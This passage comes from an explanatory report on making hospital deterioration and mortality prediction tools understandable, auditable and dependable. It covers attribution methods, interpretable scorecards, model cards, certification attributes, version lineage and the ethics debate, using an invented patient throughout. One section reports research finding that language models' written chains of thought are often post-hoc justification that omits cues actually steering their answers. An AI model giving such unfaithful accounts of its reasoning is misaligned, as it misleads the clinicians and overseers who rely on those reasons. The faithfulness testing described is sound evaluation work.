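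The method can't explain the invented tool because a decision tree's output changes in steps, so the slope the method relies on is zero almost everywhere. The reference patient also needs to be chosen carefully, since the usual default of setting every input to zero would give that patient no heartbeat.

### Reasons that change over time

These methods explain a score at one moment, but the intensive care clinicians in Toronto wanted to see the change in the patient that had led to it. For a weighted sum, subtracting each input's earlier contribution from its current one shows this. If the invented patient was breathing at 18 a minute at 22:00 and her other values were the same, her risk at that time was 11%, and the whole rise to 24% comes from the change in her breathing rate.

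Neural networks that read a raw series of measurements are much harder to explain this way. If a model takes 97 inputs at 24 hourly points, an explanation has to divide the credit among 2,328 values. The 02:00 reading usually resembles the 01:00 reading, so the split between them may be close to arbitrary. Developers can add up the shares by input and period, so that the screen shows, for example, one entry for breathing rate over the last six hours.

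Some networks also compute attention weights, which set how heavily each time point counts towards the result. Tonekaboni and colleagues warned that these weights, though they resemble an explanation, can be inconsistent. They cited Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, who showed in 2019 that very different weights could yield the same prediction. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) built an intensive care model around attention and chose not to use its weights as explanations.

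### Testing the reasons

A plausible list may still describe the model inaccurately. Bakumenko and colleagues ask developers to test for this before clinical evaluation, but each test they recommend can fail in its own ways.

A deletion test resets the listed inputs to typical values and reruns the model. In a stricter version, the developer resets them one at a time, first from the top of the list and then in random order. If the list is faithful, the risk should change faster in the listed order than in the random one. In the two-input example, resetting breathing rate alone lowers the risk by 15 points, from 24% to 9%, and resetting lactate alone lowers it by 14 points. Yet their Shapley values are 10 and 9. Both calculations are correct, but a nurse could easily misread breathing rate's "10 points" to mean that the risk would be 14% if that input were reset, when it would be 9%.

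Inputs that duplicate each other cause the opposite problem. If a model uses both systolic and mean blood pressure, resetting one may barely change the prediction because the other carries nearly the same information, so neither appears to matter. Resetting can also create impossible patients, as before, and the model's output for them is poor evidence of how it behaves on real ones.

Parameter randomisation tests an explanation method by replacing what the model learned with random numbers, which should change the reasons the method gives. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that, on image classifiers, some popular methods highlighted nearly the same areas before and after. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture. Rudin shows a related failure, in which the areas highlighted as evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky look essentially the same as those highlighted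 for a flute. A ward tool would fail in the same way if it put breathing rate and lactate at the top of every list of reasons whatever the model had learned, and clinicians might well find such a list reassuring.

To test stability, the developer changes the inputs by less than the measurement error, say from 24 breaths a minute to 23, and compares the lists of reasons. Some explanation methods fail because they rely on chance. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the outputs for random variations on the patient, so two runs on identical data can give different reasons. In other cases the prediction tool itself is unstable. A decision tree that splits at 38 °C treats 37.9 °C as a different condition. Ambags and colleagues avoid this by letting a temperature count as partly high. If a tree's predicted risk does jump at 38 °C, a list that jumps with it is faithful, and a smoother one would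 hide the defect. Developers therefore need to see the risk next to the list to tell whether the tool or the explanation method has failed.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin's answer to these problems is to build models that people can follow instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while calculating them differently. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and claimed that the score depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

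This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which replace the first model with a second one. Shapley values come from the model's own outputs and add up to the prediction, so they are better described as incomplete than wrong. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which would also be a fair label on a ward screen.

Interpretable models, in Rudin's sense, have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries. Longer forms are also more likely to contain a mistake. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

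Rudin has since helped to build hospital versions, as senior author of *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which presents an algorithm that searches for accurate scorecards with few variables. On its 15-variable card, a 71-year-old gets 7 points for age, and a breathing rate that stays above 17 throughout the first day adds 9. A nurse could add up the points by hand, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk of dying in hospital. The developers can also require a risk to rise steadily with a measurement, so that noise in the data doesn't produce a rule that makes no medical sense.

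Zhu and colleagues built the cards on records from one database and tested them on another, eICU, which covers many US hospitals. Cards with 15 and 40 variables reached AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.864, respectively. APACHE IVa, an established score that needs 142 variables, reached 0.873. In their comparison with machine-learning models, random forests (large collections of decision trees) ranked patients best, but they used about a million parameters, while the cards used at most 82.

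### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as laboratory results. She says interpretable models also help analysts find faults in their data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reworking the data brought significant gains.

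Several comparisons support her. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis of 145 sound comparisons in which machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression. That analysis covered only AUROC, and most of the studies did not report calibration. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model that adds up one learned curve per input scored 0.8430, while leading black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440.

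On other tasks, simpler models do perform worse. Uddin and colleagues predicted deaths among patients who had already spent 48 hours in intensive care. Logistic regression trailed gradient-boosted trees by 0.02 or less at the hospital where they developed the models, but by about 0.09 across 205 other hospitals. In the invented 1,000-patient ward, a gap of that size would mean the simpler model put roughly 4,300 more of the 47,500 pairs in the wrong order.

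That logistic regression was hardly readable, however, because it used six summary statistics for each of 42 measurements, more than 250 inputs in all. Its results therefore test simple arithmetic more than they test Rudin's proposal. Her cards performed well on the same multi-hospital database, but the two sets of results together can't settle the question because they come from different groups of patients. APACHE IVa scored 0.873 on the patients Zhu and colleagues selected and 0.788 on those Uddin and colleagues selected, so the second group was evidently harder to rank.

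Which model performs best also depends on what is being predicted. A benchmark reproduced in *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) compares models on several tasks using the same hospital records. For predicting admission to intensive care, the task closest to a deterioration alert, logistic regression scored 0.701, gradient-boosted trees 0.799 and a large model pretrained on patient histories 0.848. For predicting new diagnoses, logistic regression had the highest average score, at 0.749, followed by 0.719 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.707 for the large model. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found that a black-box model predicted falls in hospital best, but that a readable score improved substantially on the existing assessment tool.

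The amount of data may be part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a random forest can need more than 20 times as many events per variable as logistic regression to perform stably. A single hospital with a few hundred deteriorations may therefore lose no performance by choosing a scorecard, while a vendor with a million admissions could lose a good deal. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends readable models as the first choice for high-stakes care, except where relationships are highly nonlinear or involve complex interactions. Developers rarely know whether this exception applies until they have tried both kinds of model.

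Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would require vendors to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. A hospital could put that requirement in a contract now. The committee would then know how many extra missed patients or false alarms to expect from a score that the nurse can check by hand.

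### Written reasons from language models

Language models seem to offer the explanations clinicians ask for, since they can give reasons in fluent prose. Many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is still unclear whether those steps describe how the model reached its answer, and researchers have adapted the deletion test to check.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes such a test on 100 medical exam questions. The researchers collect a commercial model's answer and its written steps, then blank out one step at a time and rerun the model. They count a step as causal if the answer changes. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues used this design on medical questions and found that only about one step in ten was causal. Removing steps improved answers about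 as often as it made them worse, which suggests that much of the text was justification after the fact. The duplicate problem applies here too, because if a chain makes the same point twice, deleting either mention leaves the answer unchanged even if the point mattered.

Other tests don't depend on deletion. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that they could steer a model's answers with cues that its written reasons didn't mention. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that commercial models also constructed reasons after the fact on realistic questions with no planted cue, at rates that varied widely between models.

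A hospital committee that scores only a model's final answers learns little about the reasons its staff will read. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated several models on 150 questions in the style of exams that US doctors take, and correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. Perhaps the models could answer the easier questions without using the steps they wrote.

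Researchers still disagree about how faithfully a model's chain of thought reflects its reasoning. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one side, and a reply listed among its references argues that a chain can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint planted in the prompt.

A written reason is most useful to ward staff as a claim they can check. If a language model writes that the invented patient's breathing rate has risen from 18 to 24 since 22:00, the nurse can check this in the chart. Links from each claim to its source, like those in Duke's Scout, make the check quicker. The nurse still can't tell from the text whether something it leaves out, such as a remark in an earlier shift's notes, changed the answer. A hospital can look for such influences by changing one fact at a time in stored charts and seeing whether the answer and the written reasons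 change together.

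## Second view: the tool's workings and history must be open to inspection

A nurse who checks the reasons for the invented patient's 24% score is judging only that score. Other people chose the tool, set its threshold at 15%, and can switch it off. Supporters of the second view argue that "understandable" and "auditable" should serve these people first. A committee or safety team needs to find out how the tool works across all patients, which data the developer used to build it, and what anyone has changed since.

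### Who decides about a tool

Many US hospitals already give this job to a committee. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey that about half of hospitals returned, usually through their chief information officer. Of the hospitals that used predictive software in 2024, 66% had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 74% held more than one group accountable. Four in five used models from the company that supplied their record system, so evaluators often depend on what the vendor discloses. Half of the hospitals also ran models of their own, which they have to document themselves.

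A committee needs more than the reasons for single scores. In April 2020 the clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan switched off the hospital's sepsis model because of false alerts. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the pandemic had changed how fever related to bacterial sepsis. An alert could have correctly listed fever as the main reason for its score, and a nurse could have confirmed the fever at the bedside, but the fault lay in what the model had learned from earlier patients.

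A model can also learn a pattern that comes from treatment. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe a 2015 pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had died less often because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. "Asthma lowers the risk" would accurately describe the score, but a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would put those patients in danger. Sendak and colleagues also describe a team whose model predicted death in hospital so that staff could discuss the goals of care early. When someone asked whether it could also decide who went to intensive care, the team saw the risk of using it that way only after thinking about how patients in the training data had been treated.

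Experts who advise hospitals mostly agree that hospitals should do this checking themselves. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' society white paper, proposes that hospitals manage AI tools much as they manage a formulary, the list of medicines a hospital has approved. The hospital would vet each tool, monitor its performance and phase out those that do badly. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, gathers the recommendations that recur in published frameworks, including that the hospital's panel should examine the data the developer used to train the tool. This advice doesn't show that better-informed committees make wards safer.

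### A structure the committee can read

The simplest way to open a tool to inspection is to use a model that people can read in full, such as the logistic regression behind Epic's Deterioration Index. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical Deterioration Prevention with AI* (2023) reports that the software also shows users how much each measure contributed. The nurse and the committee could therefore use the same weights. The index is proprietary, however, and a hospital can inspect even a readable model only if the vendor shares the whole formula.

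Some tools rely on models that nobody can read, for instance to use free-text notes. A developer can still make the rule that combines those models open to inspection, as *Before the Clinic* requires. That paper quotes a clinician who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". Two of its three authors helped build a tool that has such an equation.

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) describes a model that uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The final test used 2,448 held-back stays, and about 11% of those patients died.

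One model in the tool processes 17 measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, hour by hour. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that keeps a running summary as it works through a sequence. A second model, a language model adapted to clinical text, takes all the notes from the same 48 hours as a single document. Each model separately estimates the patient's risk of death.

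A logistic regression then joins the two risks. It converts each one to log-odds and rescales it, so that 0 stands for the average patient and 1 for one standard deviation above average. It multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

log-odds of death = b + (w₁ × vitals) + (w₂ × notes)

Suppose b is −2.6 and the weights are 0.9 for vital signs and 0.7 for notes. An invented intensive care patient (not the woman on the ward) scores +1.5 on vital signs and −0.4 on notes:

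−2.6 + (0.9 × 1.5) + (0.7 × −0.4) = −2.6 + 1.35 − 0.28 = −1.53

Log-odds of −1.53 convert to a risk of 18%. The modality attribution uses the two contributions from the same sum, which have sizes of 1.35 and 0.28. The vital signs therefore account for 1.35 / 1.63, or 83%, and the notes account for 17%.

These shares are easy to misread because they leave out direction. The vital signs raised this patient's risk, and the notes lowered it from the 22% it would have been with an average notes score. A screen that shows only "vital signs 83%, notes 17%" hides this. The shares also compare the patient with an average one, so a patient whose vital signs score is exactly average gets a vital signs share of zero, however reassuring or worrying that average is.

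The separate scores are perhaps more useful to a committee than the shares. In the test data, both models put the risk below 50% for 78.8% of patients, of whom 3.8% died. Both put it above 50% for 5.1%, of whom 66.9% died. The two estimates were on opposite sides of 50% for the remaining 16.1%, of whom 27.9% died. A hospital could decide in advance to require a senior review when the models disagree in this way.

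A committee could also notice that the notes model gave the high risk in 360 of the 394 disagreements, probably because it overestimated risk before the developers recalibrated it. If a single network had processed the notes and measurements together, there would have been no separate estimates to compare.

### What the open structure cost

The combined tool reached an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the notes model and 0.855 for the vital signs model. Bakumenko and colleagues relied mainly on the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises how positive predictive value changes as a tool identifies more of the deaths. A tool that guessed at random would score about 0.11, the share of patients who died. The combined tool scored 0.565 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.625) and the notes model 0.526 (0.462 to 0.586). The intervals overlap considerably, so the size of the gain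 is uncertain.

Openness did not clearly reduce accuracy. The developers tried five other ways to join the same two models. A random forest reached an AUPRC of 0.490 and a small neural network 0.535, while a plain average of the two risks reached 0.562. A complicated rule can add little when there are only two numbers to combine. The developers did not train a network that learns from notes and measurements together, which would have been a harder comparison. They put recent results on the same task at roughly 0.53 to 0.62, so a less open tool could do better.

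The calibration results are mixed. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was 0.982. In the three groups above, average predicted risks were 4.4%, 67.4% and 31.1%, close to the observed death rates. But the developers report an expected calibration error of 0.133. On the usual definition, this means predicted and observed rates differ by 13 percentage points on average, which is more than the death rate itself. This error is hard to reconcile with the other results, and a committee should ask how the developers calculated it before relying on any of these figures.

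The tool is also designed to fall back on the vital signs model's recalibrated risk when notes are missing. In the test, this gave an AUROC of 0.854 and an AUPRC of 0.456. The developers simulated missing notes by ignoring the notes of patients who had them. They had already excluded patients with no notes in the first 48 hours, who may well differ from the rest, so the test can't show how well the fallback would work for them. Recalibration seems to have been a mistake here, since it lowered the vital signs model's AUPRC from 0.485 to 0.456 and barely improved its calibration error.

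The design's main limit is that both component models stay opaque. A committee can see that the vital signs model contributed +1.35 in the invented case, but can't follow how the LSTM turned 48 hours of data, 76 numbers for each hour, into that patient's score. The developers use Integrated Gradients to explain the component models, with the weaknesses described under the first view. Their analysis of the notes lists phrases such as "poor prognosis" among those that raise the predicted risk. The notes model may therefore be repeating what the clinicians had already concluded, in which case the tool adds less than its AUROC implies.

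Bakumenko and colleagues tested the tool only on past records from a single centre, and no clinician tried it. They call for tests at other hospitals. They have shown that a committee could inspect the joining rule, but nobody has studied whether doing so would improve the committee's decisions.

### Model cards and labels

A committee needs documents that state what a tool is for and which patients the developer left out, because it can't learn this from how the tool's parts fit together. The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages to go with every released model. They were responding to cases in which people discovered a model's errors only after release, such as face analysis software that did much worse on darker-skinned women.

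"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper recommends that developers break results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. It also recommends a version number, so that readers can match known faults to the right version of the model. The card's intended readers include organisations deciding whether to adopt a model.

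The original format lets developers leave out too much. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may not be able to describe its training data in full, and they don't expect it to reveal proprietary methods. A hospital could therefore lose the section it needs most, the one on training data. Nobody could have explained the odd asthma result without knowing how the patients in the data had been treated.

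The Model Facts label adapts the idea to medicine. Sendak and colleagues designed it as a single page for clinicians, modelled on the product information for food, drugs and devices. Their example, for a sepsis model, warns staff not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let it assign treatment automatically. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with results from its own patients, and a body similar to a pharmacy committee should approve both the model and the label. Sendak and colleagues described their design as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing.

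The label is written for clinicians, but most of it describes the tool as a whole. A nurse who has read it knows when to disregard an alert, even if the screen shows no reasons for the score.

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, vendors and other organisations, has drafted a longer card. CHAI (2024) applies it to a tool in a particular use, not to the general model underneath, and expects hospitals to use it when buying tools and tracking the ones they own. For each result, the developer has to state the goal of the measure, describe the test data and interpret the figure. The developer also has to say whether the test was internal (on the same population as the training data), external, local or prospective. This matters because an AUROC of 0.83 from an internal test is much weaker evidence for a new hospital than the same figure from that hospital's own wards.

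CHAI states that the card does not replace an independent evaluation. Its page *Applied Model Card* still describes the card as a draft release and links to a public registry where vendors can publish completed cards. The worked example there is Aidoc's tool for flagging suspected bleeding in brain scans.

### The 31 source attributes

US certification rules went further and specified the content. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the certification of health records software, issued the rules. In its guide to them, ONC (2024) sorts the 31 source attributes for predictive tools into nine groups.

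| Group | Items | What the description covers |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact, funder, the value the tool produces, the type of output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinical decision |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Criteria for including patients in the training data; use of nine characteristics such as race, sex and date of birth; how representative the data are; how relevant they are to the intended setting |
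| Fairness process | 2 | Approach to fair output; steps to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the outside test took place, who ran it, how representative its data were, how it worked |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source; both again on outside data; studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How, and how often, someone checks validity and fairness; results for both on local data |
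| Updates | 2 | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems |

A committee most needs the items on validity in local data, which are also the hardest for a vendor to supply because they depend on the hospital's own patients.

Vendors of certified record software had to write these descriptions, but only for tools they supplied as part of it. They did not have to describe models that a hospital built itself or bought separately, but their software had to let staff enter the same information for those models and add further items. The software did not have to show the descriptions to anyone beyond "a limited set of identified users", so a ward nurse might never see them. ONC said that the rule did not approve tools or guarantee their quality.

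Surprisingly, the list omits the version number, the type of model, the clinical measurements it uses, the alert threshold, and what happens when data are missing. The safety investigator could read all 31 descriptions without learning what the invented tool does with a day-old lactate. ONC did require release and revision dates for decision support based on published guidelines, but not for predictive tools.

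Other formats fill some of these gaps. Mitchell and colleagues and CHAI both include the version and the type of model. Mitchell and colleagues also include the decision threshold, and CHAI includes the source of the inputs. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* combines Duke's original label with extra fields for the source attributes. None of these templates has a line for missing data, although *Before the Clinic* asks developers to document how they prepare the inputs. Whatever the law should require, a hospital can use the 31 items as a checklist and add what they leave out.

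### A card for the invented tool

A short card for the running example might look like this. Every entry is invented.

| Entry | Ward deterioration tool |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, in use here since 1 September |
| Output | Probability of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, updated every 15 minutes |
| Model | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to reassess an adult on a medical ward |
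| Do not use for | Deciding who gets an intensive care bed; children; patients receiving end-of-life care |
| Inputs | Vital signs, laboratory results, urine output and age; not mental state or nursing notes |
| Missing data | Last value carried forward; lactate and blood gases expire after 24 hours, after which the tool assumes a typical value |
| Development data | 400,000 adult admissions to six city hospitals, 2017 to 2022 |
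| Local test | 1,000 patients at a 15% threshold: 30 of 50 deteriorations caught, 70 false alarms |
| Known limits | No test on surgical wards; calibration in patients over 85 unknown |
| Owner and review | Lead nurse for deteriorating patients; committee review every three months |

Several questions from earlier sections now have answers. The nurse who notices that the patient has become confused can tell from the inputs line that the 24% doesn't account for the confusion. The investigator can see why the score might change at 04:10. If the surgeons ask for the tool, the committee knows the tool would need a new local test first.

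A careful committee would read the development line and ask for more. Patients at six city hospitals might be very different from those at a rural one. The tool also counts early transfers to intensive care as deteriorations, so the model has partly learned when those six hospitals chose to transfer people. A hospital with fewer intensive care beds would transfer fewer patients at the same level of illness. The displayed risks might then be too high, and nobody could work that out from the reasons given for one score.

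The nurse can't learn from the card why this patient reached 24%. Its quality also depends on the person who fills it in, and we need evidence on whether vendors complete such documents and whether anyone reads them.

### Lineage and versions

A card describes a tool at one moment. Lineage is the record of the steps that led there, from the original patient data to the software on the ward. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed lineage format for language models that process clinical notes, but most of the steps apply equally to the invented tool. A developer extracts the data, labels the outcomes, splits the patients into groups for training and testing, trains the model, evaluates it, and releases it. The record holds the settings needed to check each step, such as the query that selected the patients or the rule that defined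 the outcome.

Imanov and colleagues want developers to track versions of the data, the code and the model separately. They identify each version by a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters a single character, the hash will almost certainly change. A hospital can therefore use hashes to confirm that the model on its server is the one the developer tested, without understanding how the model works, although this doesn't show that the test was any good. The developer can also share the hashes, settings and summary statistics when privacy law prevents it from sharing the patient data.

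Versioning the model alone is not enough. Suppose the developer of the invented tool decides that a lactate result should expire after 12 hours instead of 24, and releases this change as version 3.3. The trees and the model's hash stay the same. At 03:10 the patient's only lactate result is just over 23 hours old. Version 3.2 uses it and estimates her risk at 24%. Version 3.3 assumes a typical lactate and estimates her risk at 10%, as in the earlier table of four runs. That is below the 15% threshold, so the nurse gets no alert.

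An investigator who had only the model's version would conclude that nothing had changed. If the code's versions were also recorded, the investigator could find the new expiry rule and ask why nobody had repeated the local test. Imanov and colleagues want such records to show, among other things, what changed between two versions when performance drops.

Their demonstration used 498,000 synthetic notes, so it shows that a team can produce these records, but not what the work would take for a hospital or vendor with years of undocumented decisions. Older tools may never have a complete lineage, because the people who chose the training data have left and nobody wrote down why they chose it.

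Vendors know when they release an update, but they may not know when a hospital changes a threshold or replaces its blood gas analysers. For this reason, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for clinicians, advises each hospital to keep its own record of the version in use and a log of changes. It recommends a proportionate reassessment whenever the version, input data, devices, patients or workflow change materially. On the invented ward, the log would have an entry for version 3.3 and another for the day the committee set the threshold at 15%.

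The remaining step is to connect these records to individual scores. HL7 develops standards for exchanging health records, and FHIR is its current format. Its draft standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, sets out how record systems can mark data that an AI tool produced or influenced. According to CHAI (2026), the draft uses CHAI's model card. If a hospital adopted the standard, someone opening the invented patient's chart could trace the 24% to the tool that produced it and then to that tool's card. The standard is still at the trial stage, and HL7 has not yet published an official version.

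## Third view: dependable numbers matter more than explanations

The invented patient's 24% could be wrong even if the hospital linked it to a complete card, a full lineage and a faithful list of reasons. If only 12 in every 100 patients with that score deteriorate, her nurse is acting on twice the real risk. People who hold the third view want hospitals to address this problem first. They ask for evidence that the displayed risks match what happens to patients, a warning when the tool is unsure, and safe behaviour when data are missing or the patients change. They argue that a tool that meets these demands deserves trust even if nobody can follow its calculation.

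### The argument from medicine's own habits

The ethicist Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. They describe London as a figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy first. London starts from the fact that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. London writes, as quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, that decisions which are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". "Associationist" here means based on what tends to occur together, without a known cause.

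Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, and it took trials to show they were wrong. London therefore gives more weight to tests of whether something works than to explanations of how it works. A hospital that picks a less accurate tool because staff can understand it will miss more illnesses and order more needless tests.

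London also argues that the pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low risk, was right about who dies under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use its score for anything else. London would confine each tool to the decisions it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. But someone had to notice the asthma pattern before anyone could ask which decisions the data supported, and people usually find such patterns by examining a model or its data.

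Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam wrote in 2021 of the "false hope" of current explanation methods. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three accept that explanations can help people study a model across many patients, but don't accept that explanations help with one patient. A user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, and so falls back on intuition. Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better, in a 2021 article covered by Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

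Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mostly to images. If a program highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody can tell whether it responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. A breathing rate in a patient's record has a plain meaning, and a nurse can check it by counting again. The objection is therefore weaker for a ward tool, though a nurse can still misread a list of reasons that doesn't name its comparison group.

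Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that explaining a black box with a second program, such as one that draws a heat map or a decision tree, only shifts the problem to that program. The user has no reason to believe that the drawing matches the black box unless someone has checked the second program too. This is a strong argument against methods such as LIME, but it doesn't apply to logistic regression, which needs no second program.

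Durán and Jongsma propose *computational reliabilism* instead. On this theory, clinicians are justified in believing a result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- Verification and validation compare the program's output with known solutions and with real data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary choice in the model.
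- A history of successful and failed implementations shows how similar systems have done.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of the specialists who assess and approve the results.

They give most weight to the experts, partly because reliability varies from place to place. The reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

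Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable result is enough to decide what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. The resident would face a similar choice even if the 24% were dependable.

They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for showing that an algorithm is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out this conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. If the later statement is right, the third view must include some of the other two views' requirements.

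Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical argument that the best explainable algorithm can at most equal the best algorithm overall, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms. This is true of the best possible algorithms, but a hospital has to choose among those that developers have built. There is evidence that random forests need far more data than logistic regression, which suggests that a developer with data on few patients may end up with a better model by considering only simple ones.

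### Patients who differ from the test data

Critics say that drugs make a poor comparison. Blackman and Veerapen quote one reply that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary care, whereas a machine-learning tool may fail at another hospital in the same city. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many of the images too bad to grade.

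Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can go out of date. They imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to suspect serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm will overdiagnose people from that postcode. Some will have unnecessary surgery, which will look successful because their tumours would never have harmed them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would expose this error.

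Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the output. They add that a wrong prediction can come with a sensible explanation. This is a good answer if the developer has described the training data, so it depends on the documents that supporters of the second view ask for.

Both sides also use imaging machines as an example. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI machines they don't fully understand. Cinà and colleagues note that radiography machines, unlike drugs, require trained specialists because the machines can fail in ways that users need to control. These points are compatible. A radiographer has to recognise a bad image but doesn't have to derive the physics. Similarly, a nurse could learn when to distrust a risk score without learning how boosted trees work.

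Cinà and colleagues also think there is no need to choose between testing a model and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their results can go out of date quickly. An explanation may show that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial.

### Responsibility and the right to contest

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a case in which Alice has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. Bob, her doctor, would choose chemotherapy, but an algorithm recommends palliative care. Bob can't explain the recommendation, but studies show that the algorithm's advice leads to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement. He follows the algorithm.

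Bob's decision seems wrong, but making the model transparent might not correct it. Bob already knows that the algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines length of life with its quality, but Alice wants to live until a particular date. Durán and Jongsma argue that the problem in such cases is that the software offers only one option, and they suggest that it should rank several suitable treatments for doctor and patient to discuss.

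The nurse with the 24% alert is in an easier position than Bob because the alert prompts a bedside assessment, which takes little effort and provides new evidence. The case for giving reasons is stronger when advice is harder to check or reverse.

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) starts from the patient's right to contest a diagnosis. It lists thirteen pieces of information that a patient would need, covering the use of personal data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of work between software and staff. Hospitals wouldn't have to give every patient all of this information, but they would always have to tell patients when they had used AI advice.

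A developer could supply most of the thirteen for a completely opaque model. Only about three come close to an explanation of the individual result: the key inputs, the alternatives with their probabilities, and the changes that would lead to a reconsideration. Even the last doesn't require anyone to read the model, because the hospital can rerun the invented tool with a breathing rate of 18 and tell the patient that her risk would have been 9%, too low for an alert. Ploug and Holm conclude that contestability doesn't reduce performance, so holders of the third view could accept it as a requirement.

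### Risks that match what happens

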